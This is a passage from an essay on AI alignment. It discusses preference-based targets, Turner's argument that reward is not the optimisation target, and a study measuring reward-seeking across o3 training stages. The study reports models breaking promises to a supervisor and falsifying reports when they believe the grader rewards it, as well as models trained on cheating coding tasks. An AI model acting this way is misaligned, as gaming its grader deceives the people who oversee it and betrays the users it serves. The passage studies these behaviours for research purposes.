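They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) casts more doubt on the goal of satisfying preferences. It argues that preferences form partly through interaction with the assistant, so a high rate of satisfaction could come from an assistant that respects its users or from one that has shaped what they want. Simulated users with fixed weights would not reveal the difference, because the assistant cannot change those weights.

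### Whether a user's reward is the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues against matching an assistant to a user's preferences even when the assistant doesn't change them. The paper accepts a single reward for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving homework problems, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. It expresses doubt that such rewards can be extended to an assistant that helps with everything, partly because some values may be incomparable.

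Another reason is that people comparing two responses are usually asked which one follows the instructions better. Their answers show how good a response is as a response of that kind, but give little information about what is good for the user's life as a whole. A reward model built from many such judgements may work well on similar requests and still be a poor guide to, for example, whether the user should be spending the evening on them.

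A developer could respond by using a different reward in each context. According to the paper, this may be adequate for limited systems, but it amounts to solving several narrow problems and stitching the answers together. A developer could also use the preferences people would have if they were better informed. This deals with some kinds of change, but not with someone whose values change without any new information. The paper therefore proposes aligning an assistant with the norms of its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant would aim to meet the ideal of a good assistant.

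I find this more plausible for strangers than for anyone else. A good hotel receptionist treats a new guest well without first working out the guest's utility function, and asks when something is unclear. But developers who use reinforcement learning to teach a model role norms still need a reward that scores how well it follows them. That reward describes a standard of conduct instead of a user.

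### From a training reward to an acquired goal

It is natural to assume that a model trained to maximise a reward wants that reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that this does not follow. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the training program changes the model's weights $w$ after an action $a$ in state $s$ by

$$\Delta w = \eta\, A\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s),$$

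where $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $A$ is how much better than expected the result was. The gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely. The reward enters only through $A$, which determines how far to move in that direction and whether to move forwards or backwards. The policy itself need not receive the reward as an input or contain any concept of it.

In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward an agent each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever computation led the agent to do so. If the agent was responding to rubbish and bins, it becomes more inclined to tidy up, without necessarily coming to care about the button. Training may also strengthen a computation nobody intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin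 at the right-hand end of a level. It learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there, because running right and seeking the coin had earned the same reward in training.

Pursuing the reward itself is another habit that earns well in training, so Turner's argument shows that reward need not become the goal, not that it cannot. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested how far it does. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves just like one that cares about the developers' wishes. The experiment therefore makes the two conflict:

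1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as articles and memos, set in a world where the grader rewards one thing and another party wants the opposite. For example, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones.
2. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
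3. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often each does what the grader is supposed to like.

If $p$ is the rate of a behaviour in the copy that believes the grader wants it, and $q$ is the rate in the other copy, the measure is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues used documents because a model might disbelieve such an odd claim in a prompt or recognise it as a test. They included a second party because, in early trials where the documents mentioned only one party's preference, models assumed that the others shared it. A model that followed the grader might therefore have been trying to please its users.

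They applied the method to four stages of the training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented European Union laws. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' preference for the grader over each of the other parties grew from the early stage to the late one. Preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some sets and uncertain on others.

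In another test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it then needed to finish its task.

| Stage of training | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each case the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The 87% is close to the late model's rate before it read any documents, so the large change came from believing that the grader rewards honesty. The late model could keep its promise, and whether it did depended heavily on what it thought would score well. A second test, in which a model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

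Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but for the model trained to please users, it ranked the grader slightly above users on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model, but only from 2 to 15 for another.

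The evidence on change during training comes from a single run, mostly on short tasks, and the models lacked the safety training that a released product gets. The method also cannot show whether a model values a high score for its own sake or seeks it for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Even so, the results fit Turner's argument better than they fit either simple view. The early model's behaviour depended only slightly on the grader, so reward did not become its goal automatically, but further training on rewards made its behaviour depend on the grader much more.

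A correct reward function would therefore not be enough for a user's assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending assistance games to chatbots by having a second language model judge whether the assistant has completed the user's hidden task. They expect this to reduce the incentive to deceive, since deceiving the user would not change the judge's verdict. But the judge is also a grader, so an assistant could learn to serve the user only as far as it expects the judge to notice.
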